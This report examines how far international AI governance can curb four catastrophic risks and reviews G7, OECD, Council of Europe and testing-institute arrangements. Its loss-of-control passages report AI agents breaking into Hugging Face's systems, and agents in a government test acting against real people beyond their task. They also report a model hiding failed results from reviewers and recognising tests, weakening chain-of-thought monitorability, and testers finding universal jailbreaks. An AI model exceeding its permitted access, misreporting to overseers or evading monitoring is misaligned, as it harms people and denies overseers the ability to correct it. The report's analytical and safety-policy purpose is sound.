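# How far international coordination on AI governance can address catastrophic risks

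## Which risks and agreements are in question, and what would count as enough

In international coordination on AI governance, governments try to agree on how companies and states may develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of that effort concerns catastrophic risks, which are possible outcomes that involve mass deaths or lasting damage to many countries at once, up to human extinction. This section covers four: AI-aided biological or chemical attack, AI-aided cyberattack on vital systems, loss of control over AI, and conflict between major powers driven by AI competition.

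Governments have signed declarations, codes and one treaty on AI, and some now seek an agreement to keep advanced systems under human control. A government's signature on a text does not mean that the text would prevent or contain a catastrophe.

### Models, compute and weights

Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In April 2026, these included Mythos, from the US company Anthropic. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, says that models of that generation found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within weeks of testing, including some that decades of human review had missed.

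Developers train a model by running it over billions or trillions of examples and adjusting its parameters (also known as weights), the numbers that determine what it produces. Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can do this, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide, so some rules apply only above a compute threshold, a fixed amount of compute. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about twelve days.

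Some developers keep their models' weights, or trained parameters, private and let customers use the models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates the power of open-weight developers to limit misuse as "almost none" and that of developers who keep their weights private as "maximum but currently insufficient".

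Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. By the panel's figures, US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. An agreement between governments therefore changes little until each government imposes it on its own companies.

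### What experts agree on and dispute

The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 and the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 give the broadest view of the evidence. The February report draws on evidence from before December 2025. The two are not fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

A biological attack with a contagious pathogen can spread across borders. Chemical agents do not spread from person to person, but an attacker using either kind of weapon may get help from a model that a company trained on another continent. Bengio and colleagues report that current AI systems can supply detailed information relevant to making such weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because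 their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make these weapons.

Experts disagree about how much this adds to the danger outside a test. An attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures. Early trials found little or no difference between people who had AI help and people who had only the internet, but the samples were small and the models are now out of date. A later trial found that AI helped substantially, though on harmless tasks that stand in for the real ones. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that AI is progressively lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

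Cyberattacks cross borders because much of the world runs the same software. Most of the world's servers run on the Linux kernel, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in it from anywhere. Experts agree that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI has so far mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale, which is not a catastrophe. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

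Newer evidence suggests that advanced AI models can help both defenders and attackers. With help from such models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. But attackers can use the same ability to find flaws, and a fix doesn't protect hospitals or power companies until they install it.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. It could cross borders because software can run on rented computers in any country. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a combination of systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree more about this risk than about the others in the assessment. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction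 plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Based on evidence from 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems were not yet capable of undermining human control.

While OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that act on their own to pursue a goal) in the summer of 2026, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio writes that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment were all present in a real system. The panel warns that a local failure could spread across borders. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that systems will stay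 controllable.

The two assessments differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel includes any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the Hugging Face incident, so it is evidence about what could contribute to a catastrophe but was not itself a catastrophe.

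AI could contribute to conflict between major powers. A government that expects a rival's AI to bring a lasting military advantage may rush its own systems into use, or attack before the rival's lead becomes decisive. Neither the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nor the *International AI Safety Report* assesses this risk. The General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters, and the report has no chapter on war between states. Both do describe a race to the bottom in which competitors cut back on safety to get ahead. That race could make conflict more likely, and the panel thinks rapid international action on shared standards could reduce the pressure to join it. The case for taking the risk of conflict seriously rests much more on strategic reasoning and history than on measurements of AI systems.

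### From shared science to joint inspection

Some forms of coordination require much more of states than others. Shared scientific work requires the least, since it can give governments a common understanding of the danger but doesn't oblige them to act. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*; the published list includes China but not the United States. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research problems, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

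Technical standards give companies in different countries common methods, for example for testing a model. In a declaration, governments state a shared view or aim. At Bletchley Park in England in 2023, for example, governments recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. A treaty can create duties, and the most demanding treaties let foreign inspectors check whether states comply.

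Lawyers distinguish binding agreements, which create duties under international law, from non-binding ones, which only express intentions. The distinction matters less than it may seem, because a state can keep a non-binding promise that suits its interests and can sign a binding treaty that demands nothing new. Treaty scholars therefore also consider an agreement's breadth, meaning how many states take part, and its depth, meaning how much it changes what they do. Greater depth often reduces breadth because demanding terms tend to drive away reluctant states.

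Parties to an agreement use verification to check that others are keeping it, and enforcement to stop, reverse or punish violations. Binding agreements do not always provide for either. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both bind their members, but only the chemical treaty has an international inspectorate.

Most of the diplomacy takes place in three settings:

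- The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- The G20 is a wider forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and it includes both the United States and China.
- The United Nations has 193 member states, so it offers the greatest breadth.

The G7 includes the United States but not China, and those two countries host most leading developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 countries, most in the global South, that do not take part in the major talks on AI governance. The panel also found that companies, states and international bodies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, with little evidence on whether they work.

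### Five tests

Without such evidence, a reader can still examine how an arrangement would have to work. Five questions apply to any arrangement, and the answers may differ by risk.

1. Participation: has every state accepted the rule whose companies, territory or armed forces could bring about this catastrophe?
2. Coverage: does the rule apply to the dangerous activity itself? A rule about products on sale, for example, misses a model that a company uses only within its own walls.
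3. Detection: would the other parties learn of a violation? They would have to find even one that relied on hidden capacity, meaning AI chips able to break the agreement that inspectors do not know about.
4. Response: could the parties then stop or reverse the violation, or make it costly enough to deter, before the damage became irreversible?
5. Timing: would the arrangement take effect before the danger arrives, and would it last as long as the danger does?

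Timing government action is especially difficult for AI. Both expert assessments describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

An arrangement has to do well on all five tests, because strength on one does not make up for failure on another. Excellent inspectors are no help if the rule allows the dangerous activity. Small weaknesses also add up. An arrangement with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only about 59% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because the chances are not independent in practice. For example, a state that plans to cheat will pick the method that inspectors are least likely to find.

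An arrangement counts as "enough" if it would probably prevent the catastrophe, or contain it before it did lasting damage to many countries. Some risk would remain, as it does under any treaty. Many agreements that fall short of this standard are still worth having, because they make a disaster somewhat less likely or give some warning of it.

### An invented agreement with 150 signatures

Suppose that 150 states, more than three quarters of the UN's membership, sign a binding treaty. Each promises that no company on its territory will train a model above a compute threshold until international inspectors have approved the safety measures. One state that hosts a leading developer refuses to sign.

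The treaty is both broad and deep, but it fails the first test because it covers dangerous training runs in 150 countries and leaves out the country where the next one may happen. The other failures follow from this gap. Inspectors have no right to enter the outsider's data centres. If they learn of a large training run there by other means, the treaty provides no penalty, because a state that never joined is not bound by its rules. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, people in all 150 member states could download them. And as companies in the treaty states fall behind, their governments will come under pressure to withdraw.

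Treaty members could withhold new advanced AI chips from an outsider if they included the governments with authority over the few firms those chips depend on. Each firm has 80% or more of the world market for its step: Nvidia in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them. Adding many states from outside the supply chain would not give the treaty the same leverage. Withholding new chips also would not affect the chips the outsider already owns.

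A pact between only the United States and China would cover countries with 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. It could do more than a 150-country treaty to slow a race to train more capable models. It would do much less against a small group that already has an open-weight model and is looking for a laboratory in a third country.

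## What each kind of catastrophe requires of states

An agreement that helps against one catastrophe can do little against another, because the number of states that must act varies with the danger. One capable government is sometimes enough to protect everybody, but some dangers require every government to be careful, since any one of them could undo the work of the others.

### Five ways in which efforts combine

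Economists call protection from a worldwide danger a global public good, meaning that it benefits everyone and nobody can exclude others from it. In the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett divides these goods into five types. Four of the examples below come from Barrett's Carnegie Council talk, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

- Single best effort: one state or a small group can supply the good for everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid.
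- Weakest link: the result depends on the state that does least. Polio can return from the last country where the virus survives.
- Aggregate effort: the result depends on the total. A tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air counts the same wherever it would have come from.
- Mutual restraint: states agree on what they ought not to do, such as test nuclear weapons.
- Coordination on shared standards: states agree on what they ought to do, and each then wants to do what the others do. International time is an example.

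The first three types differ in how much they depend on every state taking part. Suppose that nine out of ten equal states make a full effort and the tenth makes none. The world gets all of a best-effort good, 90% of an aggregate good and none of a weakest-link good. Climate agreements provide an aggregate good, so they can achieve a lot with partial membership, but they are a poor guide to preventing a danger that one non-member can release.

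Shared standards are easier for states to maintain than mutual restraint. Once most countries use the same clock, for example, a country gains nothing by abandoning it. But suppose two powers get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a power that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing earns a power one point more whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) wrote that when states face it only once, leaving each to decide for itself is "fatal to the collective good". In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016), Barrett argued that states generally find it fairly easy to coordinate, but struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements. Negotiators therefore have a much better chance of success if they can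 turn a problem of restraint into one of shared standards.

Few real dangers fit one type exactly. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) studied less strict versions, which they call "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. With a weaker-link good, the smallest effort matters most, but the other efforts still count. Their examples of the two include dike building and measures against computer viruses.

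### How quickly a weakest link gives way

Suppose that each of n states hosts a developer with a dangerous model, and that each state has a probability q of failing to contain its model, meaning that someone steals it, publishes it or uses it to cause mass harm. If the failures are independent, the chance that every state succeeds is (1 − q)^n. If q is 5%, that chance is about 77% for 5 states and 36% for 20. For 20 states to have a 90% chance of all succeeding, each would have to reduce its risk of failure to about 0.5%.

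The exponent also grows with time. If q is a yearly risk, five states that must avoid failure for four years face the same odds as 20 states that must avoid it for one. And n tends to rise, because more developers reach a given level of ability each year and open-weight models trail the leading models by only months.

Independence is a strong assumption, because states may all do well in calm years and all cut corners during a race. Suppose that q is zero in calm years and 10% in racing years, and that the two are equally likely. The average risk is still 5%, but 20 states now have a 56% chance of complete success, because the failures bunch together. This is less reassuring than it looks, because in racing years several states fail at once, just when the others would need their help. A shared cause can also add a new risk. If every state relies on the same flawed safety test, careful work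 by each state does not help.

Defences change the result more. If vaccines, backups or quick police work stop four out of five failures from becoming catastrophes, the effective risk per state falls from 5% to 1%.

| Number of states | Independent failures | Failures bunched in bad years | Independent failures, with defences that stop four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 90% |
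| 20 | 36% | 56% | 82% |

The last column assumes that each failure gives an attacker a single chance. Anyone who downloads a published model can try as many times as they like. If defences stop 99% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. Partly for this reason, the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want stronger safeguards before any irreversible release of a model (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

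### Biological and chemical attack

Keeping dangerous help away from attackers is a weakest-link problem, because someone who cannot get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model, or download one and strip the safeguards out. According to a UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found some way round the safeguards of every system it tried, and protection varied between companies. Finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules, took its testers minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A delay of hours will put off a casual user, but probably not a patient group planning a mass attack.

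The evidence so far suggests that AI would give such a group real and growing help, but nobody has shown how much it would help with a complete attack. The institute published its first overview of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Its testers found that leading systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. They also found that the systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. This fits the UN panel's view that attackers need less and less expertise, but an attacker would also have to produce enough of an agent and deliver it, which a laboratory task does not test.

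Defence is harder to classify. A vaccine is a best-effort good, since one successful team can supply the world if its government shares the result. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%, but it stays near 50% if all three depend on the same doubtful method. Watching for outbreaks is a weaker-link good, because a disease spreads furthest from the place that detects it last, though good surveillance elsewhere still saves lives.

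Chemical agents fit the weakest-link type less well because they are not contagious. One lapse harms mainly the places the attacker can reach, and only a very large or repeated attack would do lasting damage to many countries. States can therefore survive more failures than they could with contagious pathogens. Governments might also use AI in their own weapons programmes, and preventing that requires mutual restraint.

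### Cyberattack on vital systems

The clearest jump in AI capabilities in 2026 is in hacking. In the AI Security Institute's earlier tests, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. The institute also tracks how long a cyber task a model can finish on its own, which was doubling every eight months. With the newer models available by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Going from doubling every eight months to every five raises yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to more than fivefold.

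Length matters because a serious attack takes several steps. An intruder has to get in and gain wider access before doing damage. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations. The result shows that models can link the steps together, but not how often they would succeed against a well-defended power company, because a simulation may lack the alert staff and alarms of a real network.

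AI-assisted attacks are also being reported outside the laboratory. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that organisations reported more of them to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The count may have risen partly because victims have learned to recognise AI's part in an attack, and it does not measure damage. That same month an attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records Burnham's view that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. The cyber centre has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to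 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). None of these attacks was a catastrophe, but attackers are already using the ability that a catastrophic attack would need.

Cyber risk is the hardest of the four to assign to one type. Finding and repairing flaws in widely used software is close to a best-effort good, since a single company's repair can protect users everywhere. Installing the repair is closer to an aggregate effort, because each hospital that updates its machines removes one target. Keeping the most capable models from criminals is a weakest-link problem, as it is for biological risk. When attackers work for governments, the remedy is mutual restraint.

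On balance, defence against cyberattack behaves like a weaker-link good. If an attack disables one unprotected water company, the disaster is local, and other countries can carry on and send help. This no longer holds when failures are correlated. If power grids in 30 countries run the same software with the same unrepaired flaw, an attacker can use one method to hit them all.

### Loss of control, with and without reliable safety methods

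What states need to do about loss of control depends on whether anyone knows how to keep a highly capable system under human control.

If reliable methods exist, states need a rule that every frontier developer must use them. When the methods add little time or expense, the rule is close to a shared standard, since most developers would want the protection for themselves. When they are slow or expensive, a developer gains by skipping them while its rivals comply, so the rule requires mutual restraint. Discovering the methods is a best-effort good, because one laboratory can publish them for all.

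If no reliable methods for controlling AI systems exist, every developer could follow the best available practice and still lose control. States would then need a rule against building certain systems, at least until someone finds methods that work. They would give up whatever commercial or military advantage they expected from those systems.

An example with invented figures shows when such a rule needs an international agreement. A government expects to gain 10 from building a system, and to lose 1,000 if people lose control of it. Its own country gains on balance if the chance of disaster is below 1%. If the disaster would do equal damage to 100 countries, the world gains on balance only if the chance is below 0.01%. Between 0.01% and 1%, the government has a selfish reason to build something that makes the world worse off. Above 1%, it has a selfish reason to stop, provided that it believes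 the estimate and does not expect a rival to build the system anyway. So when experts disagree about the probability, they are also disagreeing about whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or mainly need to persuade and reassure one another.

The newest official evidence on the technical question comes from Britain. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described systems that evade human control as a potential future risk (quoted by the House of Lords Library). The leaders of the AI Security Institute (2026) were more urgent in a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. They said they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for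 substantially more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also told the prime minister there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend.

They are concerned partly about how fast AI could advance. Companies already use AI to build their next models, and Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems come to do most of this work, capabilities could grow faster and people could have less time to check each new model.

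The other part is oversight. A company that cannot guarantee a system's behaviour can still monitor it and block harmful actions, often by having one model review another's work. Faisal reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That figure rose to 51% when it also had the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its behaviour in tests may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

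Three days after the letter, the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They define an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. While testing frontier models before release, they found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points the same way. It measured how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, and how far models can control what they do write. Better initial training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, and later stages of training could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call these imperfect proxies, but conclude that written reasoning will become less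 useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, outside the task it had set. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then brought in tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute's specialists in dangerous AI had failed to keep the agents within their limits, but they regained control and learned from the failure.

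For systems much more capable than today's, the evidence favours the second case, because reliable methods do not yet exist and one of the main substitutes for them is getting weaker. Requiring developers only to use current methods would not be enough for such systems. The evidence does not show that good methods are impossible, or how far capabilities can rise before current methods fail. It therefore supports a conditional rule more strongly than a permanent ban. Under such a rule, nobody would build systems beyond a certain level of capability until developers could show that those systems would stay under control.

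Under such a rule, loss of control combines the two hardest types, because states must restrain themselves and a single defector may be enough to cause the disaster. Defences help less here than against a pathogen, because once control is lost, people can no longer stop the system.

### Conflict between major powers

Preventing conflict driven by AI competition mainly requires mutual restraint. Each power would be safer if neither rushed untested systems into its forces or used AI to threaten the other's nuclear deterrent, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Few states need to take part, and the United States and China matter most. Adding many other countries to an agreement would do little to reassure either of them about the other.

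Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when the two sides meet repeatedly. With the payoffs given earlier, a power that breaks the agreement gets 4 points instead of 3 for one round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round if its rival responds by racing permanently. It gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. States could then forgive small lapses, provided each side sees the other's moves in time to respond. But if one side expects a breakthrough to decide the contest, it has no later punishment to fear, and restraint becomes as fragile as in a single game.

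War can also start by mistake. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists the use of advanced models to probe nuclear command systems among the dangers that worry the major powers. A government that detected such probing might mistake the work of a criminal, or of an AI agent out of control, for the start of an attack. Common rules for reporting incidents and a direct line between capitals would reduce that risk. These are shared standards, which both sides have reason to keep even while they compete.

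### What each risk asks of states

In the last column, a failure means that one participant does not do its part.

| Risk | Who must take part | What they must do | Failures they can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided biological or chemical attack | Every state that hosts a developer of a sufficiently capable model; for defence, all states | Keep dangerous help from attackers, watch for outbreaks and share vaccines | Almost none for a contagious pathogen; some for chemical agents |
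| AI-aided cyberattack on vital systems | States with leading AI and software companies; every state that runs vital systems; states with hacking forces | Restrict the most capable models, repair flaws, install the repairs and refrain from attacking vital systems | Several separate failures, but very few if vital systems share a flaw |
| Loss of control, if reliable safety methods exist | Every state that hosts a frontier developer | Make developers use the methods | Few, and none where a system would escape beyond recall |
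| Loss of control, if they do not exist | Every state where someone could build such a system | Prevent anyone from building it until reliable methods exist | None |
| Conflict between major powers | The United States and China first, then other major military powers | Hold back from destabilising uses of AI and keep a way to explain incidents | Small lapses that the rival can see and answer; none that gives a decisive lead |

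## Who has agreed to what: the G7 and its partners

Because the G7 includes the United States, a rule that all seven governments imposed on their own companies would cover much of the activity behind three of the four risks. The seven have not made such a rule. Since 2023 they have agreed on what a careful developer should do and on a questionnaire in which developers describe what they do, but neither is binding. Four of the seven and the European Union have also signed a treaty on AI that is not yet in force.

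### The Hiroshima code of conduct

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). On 30 October they issued guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for developers, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy. That December, ministers included both in a wider framework and extended the principles to everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI.

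The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to take 11 actions. These include testing their systems before and after release, reporting publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights from theft. The tests should look for dangers including help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code therefore touches on three of the four risks. It does not cover the fourth, governments using AI against each other, because it is for the organisations that develop AI.

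The code leaves developers plenty of room for interpretation. It says they should attend to these dangers "as appropriate" and act in proportion to the risk. The governments also tell them not to build systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but they don't define "substantial" or say how much danger should make a developer stop. So two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both believe they had followed the code.

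The G7 meant the code as a stopgap until governments had developed "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It also left each jurisdiction free to implement the code in its own way.

### What companies report, and what happens if they do not

In March 2024 G7 ministers promised to monitor how companies apply the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, drew up a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025. The original version had 39 questions under seven headings (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). Among other things, companies explained how they look for risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

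Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Many questions asked only whether a company did something, not how. Most companies did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some large developers referred readers to their own policy documents, which they can later change. A government could learn from such a report that a company tests for biological risk, but not whether its latest model is dangerous.

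On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0. It is simpler, has different questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and takes account of AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The OECD site lists 25 reports dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026, the newest from 19 November.

These totals are a poor measure of how much of the frontier the reports cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all reported in 2026, and an unnamed American entry is probably Google's. No entry names Meta, xAI or Mistral, although Mistral had pledged to report. Amazon had also pledged, but its only report dates from 2025. No Chinese company appears in either year. Many of the newcomers, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, are far from the frontier.

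A company that never reports faces no penalty. When a company does report, staff follow the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* and check that it is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants if the company goes a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives false information, or acts inconsistently with its report. But nobody is assigned to look for false reports, so the OECD would probably depend on a journalist or an employee to expose one.

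According to Bogen and colleagues, 57 countries and one region had joined the process's Friends Group by January 2026. Members support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but joining does not oblige them to make their companies report.

### What the leaders adopted at Évian

In their declaration on digital technology of 29 May, G7 ministers praised the revised questionnaire and recognised that malicious actors could misuse AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons (G7, 2026). Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The omission suggests that the process was not a priority for the leaders, although it does not end the process.

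The G7 leaders' agreement on frontier AI is one paragraph of their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, including those for the financial system. The leaders also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice, "as appropriate". The group's work could help banks prepare for AI-aided attacks. The paragraph sets no limits on developers and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

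A second text, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), supports common standards for assessing AI models, but only to judge their effect on minors' safety. It would not commit any government to a shared test for, say, hacking ability. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) nonetheless presents the call as a general agreement on how to evaluate AI.

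The leaders also had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), they discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the meeting ended without binding commitments.

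*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts G7 governments' compliance with past summit commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74%. For the commitments they made in 2025 on AI, quantum and digital technology, compliance is 91% overall and 84% for the United States. These scores are good, but they don't measure how much governments promised, and a government can honour a commitment to "further discuss" a risk by holding a meeting.

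### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and it will be binding on those that do.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories and one ratification by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A signature shows support, while ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed but not ratified. France, Germany and Italy did not sign separately, since the EU joined on behalf of its members for matters within its powers. The convention will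 enter into force at least three months after it receives five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

It would be of limited use against catastrophic risks because members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. It therefore could not restrain the military competition that might lead to war between major powers.

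Each member chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". In declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway and the EU say they will apply the obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. If the United States ratified the convention, it could also choose other measures, and its developers might notice little change.

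Once the convention is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties to review how it is working. Each must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Members would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no international inspectors or fines, so pressure on a member that neglected its duties would come mainly from the other members and its own courts and public.

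### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced AI in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, the G7 countries, the EU and several others, including Singapore and South Korea, agreed to link such institutes in a network. Kenya later agreed to join. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates it. The American institute has changed its name twice, and since October 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

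The members work together on how to test AI. In a joint exercise in July 2025, they examined ways of evaluating AI agents, focusing on cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. This technical work is slow, but a serious agreement would depend on it. Suppose governments agreed to restrict any model that succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks. One institute might measure a model's success rate at 40% and another at 60% only because the second gave the model more time or better tools. The two institutes would then disagree about whether the restriction applied.

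The network cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release. The American institute works through agreements with developers. It signed them with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report. The EU's AI Office, also a member, can demand information from developers, but that power comes from EU law.

In their May declaration, the G7's digital ministers promised to discuss with members of the network how to make risk assessments easier to compare. If the talks succeed, governments could rely on one another's results. They would still need a separate agreement on what to do when a model fails an assessment.

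### Pax Silica and access to American models

The United States has put more diplomatic effort into supply chains than into common safety rules. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration after a summit in Washington in June 2026. Ten of them joined at that summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

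The G7 and its partners include the governments with authority over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, but they have not agreed to withhold chips from countries that refuse a safety agreement. At the Washington summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department plans to fund a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports, but the stated purpose is to speed up trade.

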